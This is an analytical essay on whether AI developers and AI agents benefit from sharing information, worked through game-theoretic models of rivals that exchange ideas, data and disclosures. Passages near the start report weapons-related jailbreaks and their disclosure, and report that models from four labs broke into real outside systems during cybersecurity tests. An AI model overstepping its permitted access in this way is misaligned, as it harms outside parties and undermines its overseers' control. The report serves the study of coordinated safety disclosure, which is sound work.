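# Information sharing between AI systems and between AI developers as a reason to cooperate

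## The argument and the conditions it needs

AI developers share information when one company deliberately tells another something the other doesn't know. AI agents can do the same. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Agents that deal with one another often serve different people or firms. Some writers on AI governance argue that exchanging information benefits each side enough that even rivals will do it out of self-interest, and that it makes both sides more willing to cooperate in other ways. Much of the argument as it applies to AI goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote at OpenAI.

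Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, finds a jailbreak in its own model. The jailbreak is a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards, so that the model will help with a chemical weapon. The company can usually fix its own model, but the same wording probably works on a competitor's model, and the competitor does not know about it.

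Current practice does not guarantee that a competitor will hear of a flaw that also affects its model. Outside researchers who find weapons-related jailbreaks can report them to OpenAI or Anthropic through bounty programmes, but only after signing confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that these agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks does allow it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that eight coordinate with other organisations in some form. However, recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the person who found the flaw has to write to every affected developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry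 body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members share such findings directly.

A company that describes a jailbreak to another company still knows the jailbreak, whereas a company that hands over a computer chip no longer has the chip. Economists call goods that can be shared this way "non-rival", a term unrelated to business rivals. The company may still lose the advantage of being the only one that knows. Had it kept quiet, its own model would have been secure and its competitor's would not, and some customers would have noticed. How much it loses by sharing therefore depends on how closely the two companies compete. A developer that regrets sharing can stop, but it cannot take back what the other has learned.

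The literature contains two separate claims. The first is that a party benefits from sharing information, so self-interest is enough to make it share. The second is that sharing makes the parties more likely to cooperate on other matters, such as safety standards or restraint. Either could be true without the other. Companies might exchange information about jailbreaks for years because each exchange benefits them, yet race as hard as ever in everything else. Or a company might lose by sharing but earn trust that makes later cooperation more likely.

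Self-regulation and the pace of AI development are two of those other matters. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees US brokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That same week ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Rivals can reach such positions for many reasons, including public pressure, so the agreement alone is not evidence that earlier sharing produced it.

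### Four kinds of information

Know-how is knowledge of how to build or run something better, including how to make AI systems safer. Some developers have more of it than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing non-profit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of two models held, while those of the other two took few resources to break. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use, which suggests weaker companies could gain a good deal from what their competitors know.

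Threat information concerns attacks, weaknesses and accidents that could affect several parties. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All four companies used the same testing vendor, Irregular, which later confirmed that the breaches were one issue. OpenAI said the test environment had live internet access although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July and that they then disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last. For months, outsiders thought the breaches were unrelated, although they all came from one fault at Irregular.

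Capability information, meaning information about how advanced a developer's systems are, is hard to separate from threat information, because a developer often learns of a danger by building something capable of causing it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, defenders learned that they had software to patch, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, formally models warnings that reach both audiences. In Ding's model, a rival that reads a true warning as a sign of progress may speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose from this, so it withholds warnings more often than a laboratory without one.

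Finally, private preferences are what a party wants and what it would settle for. They matter most for AI agents that bargain. If a buyer's agent reveals the highest price its client would pay, the two sides may find a deal they would otherwise have missed, but the seller's agent can also ask for exactly that price.

### Games, promises and proof

Whether rivals will share information depends on the kind of game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two companies are in this position if each would rather receive information than give it, but both would gain from a full exchange.

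Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, but goes home with nothing if the other chases hares. The only obstacle is doubt about the partner, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Askell and colleagues therefore treat the stag hunt as the easier problem, because any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

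Players who can talk will not necessarily do better. Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate should change nothing, because a player who means to defect would make the same promise. The promise can help in a stag hunt, where a player who believes it does best by cooperating too.

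Verifiable disclosure is stronger because the receiver can check the information, so the sender can withhold it but not falsify it. A jailbreak is verifiable in this sense, since a competitor can test it on its own model. A developer's statements about its conduct are harder to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) ask how a developer could verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners", and they recommend outside audits, records of how systems were built, and the sharing of incidents. They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence can support or undermine, and they expect the evidence to establish likelihood more often than certainty. Even if companies could prove everything they disclosed, a company that sent nothing might have found nothing or might be hiding what it found.

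### What each party gains and loses

A small model makes the conditions for the first claim exact. Two parties meet in a series of rounds, and in each round each has something that the other would like to know. They decide at the same time whether to share it. If the parties are AI agents, the gains and losses are those of the people or firms they serve. Three quantities matter:

- *b* is what a party gains from the information it receives.
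- *k* is what a party loses because its rival now knows more.
- *h* is what a party gains because a better-informed rival causes fewer accidents that hurt both.

The giver loses *k* and gains *h* by sharing, while the receiver gains *b*. If neither shares, both get zero. Each cell below lists A's result before B's.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | *b* − *k* + *h*, *b* − *k* + *h* | *h* − *k*, *b* |
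| A withholds | *b*, *h* − *k* | 0, 0 |

Sharing changes A's own result by *h* − *k*, whatever B does. If *h* is at least *k*, A loses nothing by sharing, even when B gives nothing back, and if *h* is larger, A gains. This is the first claim in its pure form, and it doesn't require A to trust B.

If *h* is smaller than *k*, each party does better in any single round by withholding. If *b* is no larger than *k* − *h*, an exchange would leave the pair no better off than if both withheld. If *b* is larger than *k* − *h*, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from an exchange but neither will start one.

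Repetition can rescue the exchange. Let *w* be the weight that a party puts on the next round, so that a gain of 1 in the next round is worth *w* today. The weight is lower when a party is impatient, and also when the relationship may end before the next round comes. Suppose that both parties share until one of them refuses, and that a single refusal ends the exchange for good. A party that keeps sharing then receives

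(*b* − *k* + *h*) × (1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = (*b* − *k* + *h*) / (1 − *w*).

A party that refuses today still collects *b* from the other's gift, and gets nothing from then on. Sharing is at least as good when

(*b* − *k* + *h*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *k* + *h* ≥ *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (*k* − *h*) / *b*.

The present value of the information a party expects to receive in the next round must be at least as large as its net loss from sharing information now. The threat to end the exchange is credible because, once it has ended, neither party gains by resuming sharing alone.

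With *b* = 10 and *k* = 4, three values of *h* give quite different situations:

| *h* | Both share | One party shares alone | One party only receives | Lowest *w* that sustains exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 each | −4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 7 each | −3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 11 each | 1 | 10 | none needed |

The threshold is (4 − 0)/10 = 0.4 at *h* = 0 and (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3 at *h* = 1. At *h* = 5 a party that shares alone still comes out ahead by 1. These thresholds are low. If *w* reflects only the chance that another round will follow, a weight of 0.4 means the relationship lasts fewer than two rounds on average. But the numbers are illustrations, and the threshold rises quickly with *k*. With *k* = 9 and *h* = 0 it is 0.9, which means a relationship of ten rounds on average.

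The parties also need not be alike, but each has to pass the test with its own numbers. A leader that learns little from a follower (*b* = 3) and loses 4 by teaching it would refuse at any weight below 1, because 4/3 is more than 1. If the leader's *h* rises to 2, the threshold drops to about 0.67. The risk of a shared accident can therefore give a leader a reason to join an exchange it would otherwise refuse.

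The threshold depends heavily on the rule that one refusal ends all sharing. If the parties instead stop for only one round after a refusal and then start again, the threshold becomes (*k* − *h*)/(*b* − *k* + *h*), which for *h* = 0 is about 0.67 instead of 0.4. Milder punishment still has advantages, because parties make mistakes and misread each other, and permanent punishment turns one misunderstanding into a permanent break. Any punishment, though, requires that a party can tell when the other has refused. A developer that keeps its best findings and sends a few minor ones is free-riding, taking the benefit of what others contribute while contributing little, and its partner may never find out.

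The exchange also needs to have no known last round. If both parties know which round is the last, neither has a reason to share in it, so neither has a reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the start. Askell and colleagues raise a related worry that if AI progress is so fast or sudden that one company could pull decisively ahead, development becomes more like a game the companies play only once.

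Much then depends on the size of *h*, which is easy to overestimate because only harm to the party that shares counts towards it. Suppose that a warning lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and that the accident would do harm worth 5,000 to the world and 500 to the company that gives the warning. The warning avoids expected harm of 50 to the world, but *h* is only 5. If the company's own loss would be 100, *h* is 1, and the company no longer benefits from giving the warning unless it gets something in return, even though the warning is just as valuable to the world. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal study of competing laboratories, has the same feature, since each laboratory counts only its share of the common hazard but keeps the whole gain from moving faster. Sharing can even make *h* negative. In Ding's model, the rival that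 speeds up after a warning makes an accident more likely, which offsets some of the warning's protection.

The four kinds of information plausibly fall at different points on this scale. A jailbreak that works on everybody's models has a modest *k*, and it has a sizeable *h* if misuse of one model would bring blame or regulation on the whole industry. Know-how about making models more capable has a large *b* for the receiver and a large *k* for the giver, with little or no *h*. Safety know-how falls somewhere between the two, partly because a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it sell better. Private preferences usually have no *h*, so agents have reason to reveal them only if they get something in return or a better deal. The values also depend on what the receiver already knows, since two pieces of information can be worth more together than apart.

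### The five factors of Askell and colleagues

The 2019 paper offers reasoning but no experiments or industry data of its own, so it serves in the debate as the origin of the argument rather than as evidence for it. Its subject is also slightly different. Askell and colleagues use "cooperate" to mean developing AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same, and "defect" to mean cutting investment in safety to gain speed. They assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that it may not.

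The argument compares expected values. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to the other's cooperation. Cooperating is rational if *p* times the value of mutual cooperation, plus (1 − *p*) times the value of cooperating alone, exceeds *p* times the value of exploiting the other's cooperation, plus (1 − *p*) times the value of mutual defection. A change in *p* or in any of the four values can favor cooperation, which gives five factors. They apply to information sharing as follows.

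| Factor | Meaning for parties that might share | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks it likely that the other will share | *p*, which matters only if later rounds count |
| Shared upside | A full exchange is worth a lot to both | A large *b* − *k* + *h* |
| Low exposure | Sharing without a return costs little | A small *k* − *h* |
| Low advantage | Taking without giving brings little | A small *k* − *h*, and a high *w* |
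| Shared downside | Mutual silence is bad for both | Silence counts as zero, so the harm it does appears as a larger *b* and *h* |

Exposure and advantage are equal because sharing leaves a company worse off by *k* − *h* whether or not the other party shares too. Although trust is on the list of factors, it does not affect the choice in a single round, because *p* cancels out when the payoffs are compared. Sharing is better only if *h* > *k*. If *k* is larger, a company that is certain of receiving its competitor's information still gains by keeping its own.

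Trust begins to matter once the parties expect to meet again. Suppose that *w* = 0.5, *b* = 10, *k* = 4 and *h* = 0, and that each party either shares until the other refuses or never shares. Two conditional sharers get 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, or 12 each. A conditional sharer that meets a party that never shares loses 4 once and stops, while the other gains 10. So the best reply to a conditional sharer is to share (12 against 10), and the best reply to a party that never shares is to withhold (0 against −4). Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a possibility that Askell and colleagues also note. Sharing is now worth the risk if *p* is at least two thirds, or about 0.43 if *h* = 1. Non-binding promises will not provide the missing confidence that the other party will share, since a party that intends never to share would make the same promise to collect its 10.

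An argument by Askell and colleagues supports the second claim. They argue that a company can raise the probability others assign to its cooperation by giving information about its intentions and conduct, and that a visible rise in trust on one side justifies a rise on the other, just as a fall justifies a fall. They suggest that companies open up in small steps, so that no single step makes defecting very tempting, and they see joint research as a way for rivals to learn what the others are working on. The reasoning fits some kinds of information better than others. A developer that describes its safety testing gives evidence of how it behaves, but if it passes on a jailbreak because *h* exceeds *k*, it has shown only that it knows its own interest, and its competitor would be rash to infer that it will also hold back a profitable model.

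An exchange might also support wider cooperation by giving each party something to lose. In the example with *w* = 0.5 and *h* = 0, refusing to share saves 4 today but forfeits future exchanges with a present value of 6, which leaves a margin of 2. If the parties agree that breaching a common safety standard will also end the exchange, the threat can deter breaches that would gain a party up to 2, not counting the value of the standard itself. But this leverage disappears where sharing is most clearly in a party's own interest. At *h* = 5, a developer that stopped sharing to punish a competitor would hurt itself, and the competitor, knowing this, has little reason to take the threat seriously.

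## Formal models of rivals who exchange ideas or data

The threat to stop sharing, which sustained the repeated exchange in the previous section, does not deter a deception that is discovered only after the exchange has ended. A company that receives a false lead may waste months on it before finding out. Economists and computer scientists have modelled rivals in this position, as well as rivals that can bind each other by contract or computer code. Their models bear on the first claim, that sharing benefits the party that shares. Most of them give the parties nothing else to cooperate on afterwards, so they leave the second claim open.

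### Ideas that need a reply

In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of conversations among competitors. Observers of Silicon Valley had reported that people at fiercely competing firms still traded ideas, and Stein wanted to know when doing so honestly would be in their interest.

Two firms, A and B, make the same product and take turns to speak. A begins with an idea that makes the product cheaper to produce. If A explains the idea honestly, B has a chance *q* of thinking of an improvement. B can explain the improvement to A, who then has the same chance of improving on that, and the conversation goes on until one of them has nothing to add. This is an extreme form of complementarity, because B cannot think of the improvement without having heard A's idea.

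A can also say nothing, or describe a bogus idea. B would find out that the idea was bogus only after the conversation, when B tried to use it.

How much A loses by being honest depends on the fraction of customers the two firms have in common, θ (theta). Each firm has its other customers to itself and keeps whatever it saves in serving them. The firms compete on price for the common customers, so the firm with lower costs wins them and earns only the difference between the two firms' costs. If the costs are equal, neither firm earns anything from the common customers.

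Suppose that A has just thought of an idea that saves an amount *s* per customer. If A keeps it, A is ahead of B by *s* and earns θ × *s* on the common customers. If A explains it, that lead disappears, but B may reply. Let each new idea save a fraction *d* of what the last one saved. The next idea is then worth *ds* and arrives with probability *q*, the one after that is worth *d*²*s* and arrives with probability *q*², and so on. Both firms end up with all of these ideas, so A profits from them only on the customers it has to itself. Honesty pays if

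(1 − θ) × *s* × (*qd* + (*qd*)² + …) ≥ θ × *s*.

The series adds up to *qd*/(1 − *qd*), and *s* cancels, which leaves

*qd* ≥ θ.

Firms that are willing to start a conversation are also willing to continue it, because *s* cancels. Hiding a later idea gains A less, but the replies A might get by sharing it are worth less in the same proportion.

A has no reason to lie in this model, because B cannot build on a false idea, so lying ends the useful part of the conversation just as silence does. Stein also considered the case without complementarity, where B is equally likely to have the next idea whether or not A has been honest. A then always gains by misleading B, because B keeps reporting honestly until the lie comes to light, and by then it is too late for B to punish it. Honest exchange is therefore impossible, however long the conversation might last.

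In one of Stein's examples, customers pay a dollar for the product, the firms have 10 per cent of their customers in common, and the chance of a reply is one half. The first idea saves 5 cents, and each later idea saves 95 per cent as much as the one before. If A hides the first idea, it earns an extra 0.5 cents per customer on average. If A explains it, the replies are worth 0.9 × 5 × 0.475/0.525, or about 4.1 cents. The firms would stop talking only if they shared more than 47.5 per cent of their customers.

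If a third firm, C, competes with B for another 10 per cent of B's customers and has not heard the idea, B can start a conversation with C once A and B have run out of improvements. The latest version of the idea contains all the earlier ones, so B would give C every improvement so far at once, in the hope of getting one more back.

| Ideas B would hand to C | Expected gain from C's replies (cents per customer) | Lead over C that B gives up (cents per customer) |
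|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 2.65 |
| 7 | 2.99 | 3.02 |

B talks to C only if it holds six ideas or fewer. Undeveloped ideas can therefore pass down a long chain of competitors, while well-developed ones stay with the few firms that developed them. This pattern is stronger when the participants are cleverer. If the chance of a reply rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of ideas from the first conversation rises from two to five, but the expected number of later conversations falls from 6 to 4.25.

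Experimenters have since tested Stein's model in the laboratory. It fits some kinds of AI developers' knowledge better than others. Researchers at two companies who are both stuck on a training method may each need the other's next idea. The model fits a finished jailbreak less well, because a competitor can patch its own model without replying. Firms in Stein's model also gain nothing from a rival's greater safety, so *h* from the previous section is zero and a firm's only reason to share is what it expects to get in return.

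### Rivals who cannot both win

In Stein's model, both firms can gain from a conversation. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, consider a case in which one side's discovery always hurts the other.

They illustrate it with two investigative journalists from competing publishers, here called Ada and Ben, who are looking for the factory behind a chemical spill. Each has narrowed the search to two suspects. They know that exactly one factory is on both lists and that it is the guilty one, but neither knows the other's list. Suppose a scoop is worth 10, being scooped is worth −4, and a false accusation is so damaging that neither will guess.

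Ada can gain by naming one of her suspects, even if Ben tells her nothing in return. Half the time, the factory she names is also on Ben's list, so he publishes and she gets −4. The other half of the time, Ben cannot use the name and publishes nothing. Ada infers from his silence that her remaining suspect is guilty, so she publishes and gets 10. If she loses nothing by the delay, her expected result is (−4 + 10)/2 = 3, compared with 0 if nobody ever discloses. Blume and Park call this the screening motive, because Ada discloses to learn from Ben's reaction.

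Suppose instead that Ben starts with three suspects. He names one, and one time in three Ada recognises it and wins. Otherwise she names one of her own two suspects, for the reason just given, and she and Ben are then equally likely to win. Ben's expected result is (−4 + 10 − 4)/3, or about 0.67. He discloses because he expects Ada to disclose in turn, which is the quid pro quo motive, or reciprocity. His expected result is positive only because the gain from a scoop is more than twice the loss from being scooped, which Blume and Park assume throughout. If the loss were 6, Ben's expected result from naming a suspect first would be negative.

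Reciprocity alone could not support any exchange here. The lists are finite, so some disclosure has to be the last, and nobody would make it in the hope of a return. Nobody would then make the earlier ones either, by the same backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a repeated game with a known final round. Screening solves this problem because whoever makes the last disclosure learns enough from the other's silence to make it worthwhile.

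Disclosure also has to be gradual. A player who names a fraction *f* of a list runs a risk of *f* that the guilty factory is among the names and the rival wins. Even if the player were sure to win in every other case, naming that many would be worthwhile only if 10 × (1 − *f*) − 4*f* is at least zero. This limits *f* to 10/14, so a player with 100 suspects would never name more than 71 at once. Blume and Park prove that the number of rounds the players may need grows without limit as the lists get longer. They also prove that players who are patient enough can always keep disclosing until one of them finds the answer. When the lists are about equally long, the players soon settle into taking turns, naming two suspects per turn.

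Small steps help even in the three-suspect example. If each period of delay reduces the value of a result by 10 per cent, Ben expects 0.53 from naming one suspect and 0.30 from naming two at once.

This all assumes that the players can withhold suspects but cannot invent them. If they could invent them, a player with three suspects would name an innocent factory that is not on the list. This could not give away the answer, and a trusting rival would respond with two real suspects. Honest exchange would then survive only in the final step, where screening makes telling the truth the better choice. The players also need to be fairly sure that their lists together identify one factory. If the lists might be identical, and a false accusation is harmful enough, no exchange ever reveals the culprit.

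A promise to reciprocate would not be enough for the players to skip the small steps. Ada could promise to send Ben two names in return for two of his, but if his first message contained the guilty factory, she could publish before he could use anything she sent. Blume and Park point out that the players would also have to promise not to act until both had disclosed.

### Firms that know something about the market

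A much older line of work concerns oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. In the 1980s economists asked whether such firms would tell one another what they knew about demand or their own costs. In the standard version, each firm decides whether to share its information before receiving it, and anything it shares is true. Xavier Vives, in *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984), solved the two-firm model for information about demand, and Gal-Or, in *Information Transmission* (1986), added information about costs. The table gives the results for two firms whose products are substitutes.

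| | Information about demand for both firms | Information about a firm's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | Conceal | Share |
| Firms choose prices | Share | Conceal |

Each result depends on how a better-informed rival behaves when demand is high, because sales are then most valuable to the firm that shared the information. If firms compete on quantity, a rival that learns demand is high produces more, which pushes the price down. If they compete on price, the rival charges more, which sends customers to the firm that shared the information.

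The results reverse when the shared information is about a firm's own costs. If a rival that chooses quantities learns that the firm has low costs, it expects the firm to produce more and cuts its own output. This helps the firm most because it is selling a lot. If the firm's costs are high, the rival produces more, but the firm loses less because it is selling little. A rival that sets prices cuts its price when it learns that the firm has low costs, taking customers from the firm when its profit on each sale is largest.

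Both results also hold for more than two firms when the firms choose quantities. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that firms share no information about demand in the only equilibrium. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that the same is true of any parameter common to all firms, but that firms fully disclose firm-specific information in equilibrium.

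Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, set out to replace these scattered results with a single theory. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a survey by Currarini and Feri, explains the theory in terms of two effects of disclosure. Disclosure can help a rival understand its own position, which benefits the discloser if firms compete on price and hurts it if they compete on quantity. It can also help the rival understand the discloser's position, which always benefits the discloser. The second effect seems to contradict Gal-Or's result on sharing cost information when firms set prices, but the survey's profit formula does not cover that case. It lacks a term for the firm's cost multiplied by the extra sales the firm wins when its rival charges more.

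In the table, each firm decides alone whether to disclose. Currarini and Feri also consider agreements under which a firm that discloses nothing receives nothing. Firms that compete on quantity and would each conceal what they know about demand can all gain from such an agreement, but only if their products differ enough. On a scale where 1 means perfect substitutes, similarity must be below 2/(*n* + 1) for *n* firms, which is about 0.67 for two firms and 0.2 for nine. Firms that meet this condition are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would conceal information that all would gain from pooling.

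The firms in these models all tell the truth by assumption. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) discusses an objection by the economist Amir Ziv to the result for costs and quantities. Outsiders do not audit a firm's internal cost figures, and a contract that punished false reports might break antitrust law. If nobody can check the reports, every firm will claim the lowest possible cost to get its rivals to produce less. The rivals know this and ignore the claims.

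Goltsman and Pavlov give an example of how strong the temptation to lie is. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 3 minus their total output. Each has a 70 per cent chance of costs of 0 per unit and a 30 per cent chance of costs of 2, and neither can make more than 0.9 units. A low-cost firm always makes 0.9 units. A high-cost firm makes about 0.33 units if it believes that its rival's costs are also high, but only 0.05 if it believes they are low. A high-cost firm earns 0.035 on average if it tells a trusting rival the truth about its costs, and 0.069 if it lies.

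A neutral go-between can change this. The firms report to it in private, and it makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies still keeps a high-cost rival's output down, but it has to choose its own output without knowing whether its rival's costs are high or low. Lying now earns 0.032, slightly less than the 0.035 from honesty. If the chance of low costs were below about 63 per cent, lying would again earn more. The example still gives an industry body a reason to publish combined findings and keep each member's report private.

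These results do not apply neatly to AI developers, because developers choose both how much computing capacity to build and what to charge. Ziv's objection applies more easily. A developer that wants to discourage competitors has reason to exaggerate how advanced its systems are, and competitors have reason to discount its claims unless they can test the systems.

### Competitors that pool training data

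The oligopoly models concern information that helps firms predict the market. Training data makes a firm's product better or cheaper, so sharing it with a rival is more directly dangerous. In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) ask when two competitors would both gain by pooling all their training data. Their main example is a city with a few taxi companies, each of which uses data on trips and traffic to schedule its drivers. The companies could give each other the data or use federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving anyone's raw data. Drug companies have tried federated learning.

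In the model, more data lowers a firm's costs. With *n* data points, the part of the cost that better predictions could remove is proportional to 1/*n*^β. A low β (beta) means a hard task, where extra data still helps a good deal even when a firm already has plenty. A second number, γ (gamma), measures how similar the two firms' products are, and ranges from 0 for unrelated products to just under 1 for nearly identical ones.

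If the firms compete on quantity, pooling raises a firm's profit when

(2 − γ) × (its own cost saving from pooling) > γ × (its cost advantage over the rival before pooling).

The firm with less data always gains from sharing because it has no advantage to lose. Two firms with equal amounts of data both gain, even if their products are nearly identical. Only the firm with more data may have reason to refuse, because it learns less from the other's data and gives up its lead. If the products are complements, so that sales of one help sales of the other, γ is negative and both firms always gain.

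Applying this criterion, and the corresponding one for price competition, gives the highest product similarity at which the larger firm would still agree.

| Data held by the two firms | Easy task (β = 1), quantity competition | Hard task (β = 0.5), quantity competition | Easy task (β = 1), price competition | Hard task (β = 0.5), price competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
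| 3 to 2 | 0.89 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove in general that harder tasks and less similar products favour pooling. Price competition, which is usually fiercer, discourages it. In these examples, the gap in how much data the firms have matters more than any of these factors. A firm with three times its rival's data refuses to pool unless the products are quite different. Similarity and difficulty had the same effects in Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations with three and four firms, where smaller groups formed as products became more alike or tasks easier.

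Rivals that would reject an all-or-nothing exchange of data can still agree to share unequal amounts. Tsoy and Konstantinov also let two quantity competitors bargain over what fraction of its data each will give. The smaller firm gives all of its data and the larger firm gives part. With a similarity of 0.8 and an easy task, their formula predicts that the larger firm gives about 5 per cent of its data when it holds three times as much as its rival, and about 42 per cent when it holds one and a half times as much. The formula is an approximation for cases where better predictions remove only a small part of total costs.

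Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* for firms that compete directly on the quality of their models. They show that these firms can always share data in a way that benefits all of them. They prefer a contract in which the firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to improve by the same proportion. For example, the leader's recommendations might satisfy 60 customers in 100 and a smaller firm's 30. If all the data together would raise the leader to 66, the smaller firm gets enough to reach 33. Neither takes customers from the other, and both sell at least 10 per cent more.

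Firms could still try to cheat by declaring less data than they have, which would let them use all their own data while giving their rivals less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that this is never profitable under their contract if extra data brings diminishing returns. They then tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, which they divided among imaginary competitors. Profits rose by 8 to 68 per cent, with the largest gains when the task was hard and the firms were similar in size. Returns did not always diminish in these data, but a firm that hid data alone gained at most 0.04 per cent, and when two firms hid data at once, neither gained more than 1.4 per cent.

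The contract needs a trusted body to collect and distribute the data. It also assumes that firms' data differ only in amount, so it does not protect against a firm that sends its least useful records. It protects the leader by keeping every follower as far behind, in relative terms, as before.

Frontier developers with similar chatbots meet the conditions that Tsoy and Konstantinov's table lists as unfavourable to sharing, and more so if one of them has a large lead. Sharing looks more promising for specialised tasks on which every company has too few examples, such as recognising rare kinds of misuse.

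### Agents that disclose on conditions

The buyer's AI agent in the previous section took a risk by revealing its client's highest price. It would be safe if it could reveal that price only to a seller's agent that had already committed to splitting the gain.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, work out what agents could achieve with this ability. In their main example, two countries dispute territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If the first country thinks this unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong opponent would reject, which leads to war. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. So the second country keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war.

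Conditional disclosure removes the obstacle. Each party submits a device, in effect a set of binding instructions, that determines what the party reveals and does based on the other party's device. The second country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device rules out an attack on the weak point and commits the first country to a fair offer. If the first country submits any other device, it learns nothing and faces the harshest response its opponent can make.

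DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. The war example shows that the ability to disclose unconditionally is not enough. Parties that had already revealed their secrets would also find it harder to punish a cheat, because the cheat could use those secrets against them.

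The devices could be computer programs that read and simulate each other. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, each waiting to see what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, so that the chain of simulations always ends. A cheat can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but if its probability is 1 per cent, the cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

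The assumptions about mutual transparency are strong. Each agent must be able to see the instructions that govern the other and be sure that those instructions are in force. Whatever an agent reveals must be provably true, and the highest price a client would pay is hard to prove. Reading an agent's code might also expose the secret the agent is protecting. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping secrets in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

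In 2023 they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had this degree of transparency and power to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. A neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values, and another agent cannot simply inspect them to find out what the network has committed to do. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated beforehand, so developers may need to cooperate to some extent before their agents can cooperate in this way.

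This is the only model here in which sharing accompanies cooperation on another matter, since the first country gets its information by giving up the attack. It still offers little support for the second claim, because the restraint comes from the binding commitment, and sharing does not make agents in the model more cooperative.

### What ties the gift to the return

In these models, giving information away for nothing leaves the giver worse off, except in the two cells of the oligopoly table in which firms share unprompted and in the screening step of Blume and Park's model. Otherwise, sharing benefits a firm when what it receives depends on what it gives. In Stein's model, complementarity creates this dependence, because a rival that has heard nothing has nothing to send back. Tsoy and Konstantinov's firms need an enforceable agreement to create it, because each would prefer to take the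 other's data and give none. Their datasets are not complements, because returns to data diminish and a second dataset is worth less to a firm that already has the first. Rivals can therefore gain from an exchange without complementarity, but they need some other way to hold each other to it.

When nobody can enforce an exchange, the value of what remains to be exchanged limits how much a party can safely give at once. This is why the journalists name a few suspects at a time and why B will not give seven ideas to C. Askell and colleagues suggested that AI companies become more open in small steps, and these models give that advice a firmer basis. They also show its limit, because some information cannot be shared in parts. A developer can describe failed experiments one at a time, but may reveal in a single sentence the insight that made a new model possible.

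Whether the receiver needs proof depends on whether the sender can gain by lying. In Stein's model, a firm that shares a false idea gets no reply, so its rival can trust what it says. But someone who shares a false suspect can get real ones in return, and a firm that falsely claims low costs can frighten a competitor, so in those cases the receiver has to be able to check. A company that lied about how carefully it tests its models could likewise win real concessions before anyone found out.

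None of these models includes *h*, the giver's gain from a rival's greater safety, so they understate the case for sharing threat information. They are a better guide to sharing know-how. Their important gap is that the firms trading ideas or data stay in business whoever is ahead, whereas in models of a technology race one developer can win outright.

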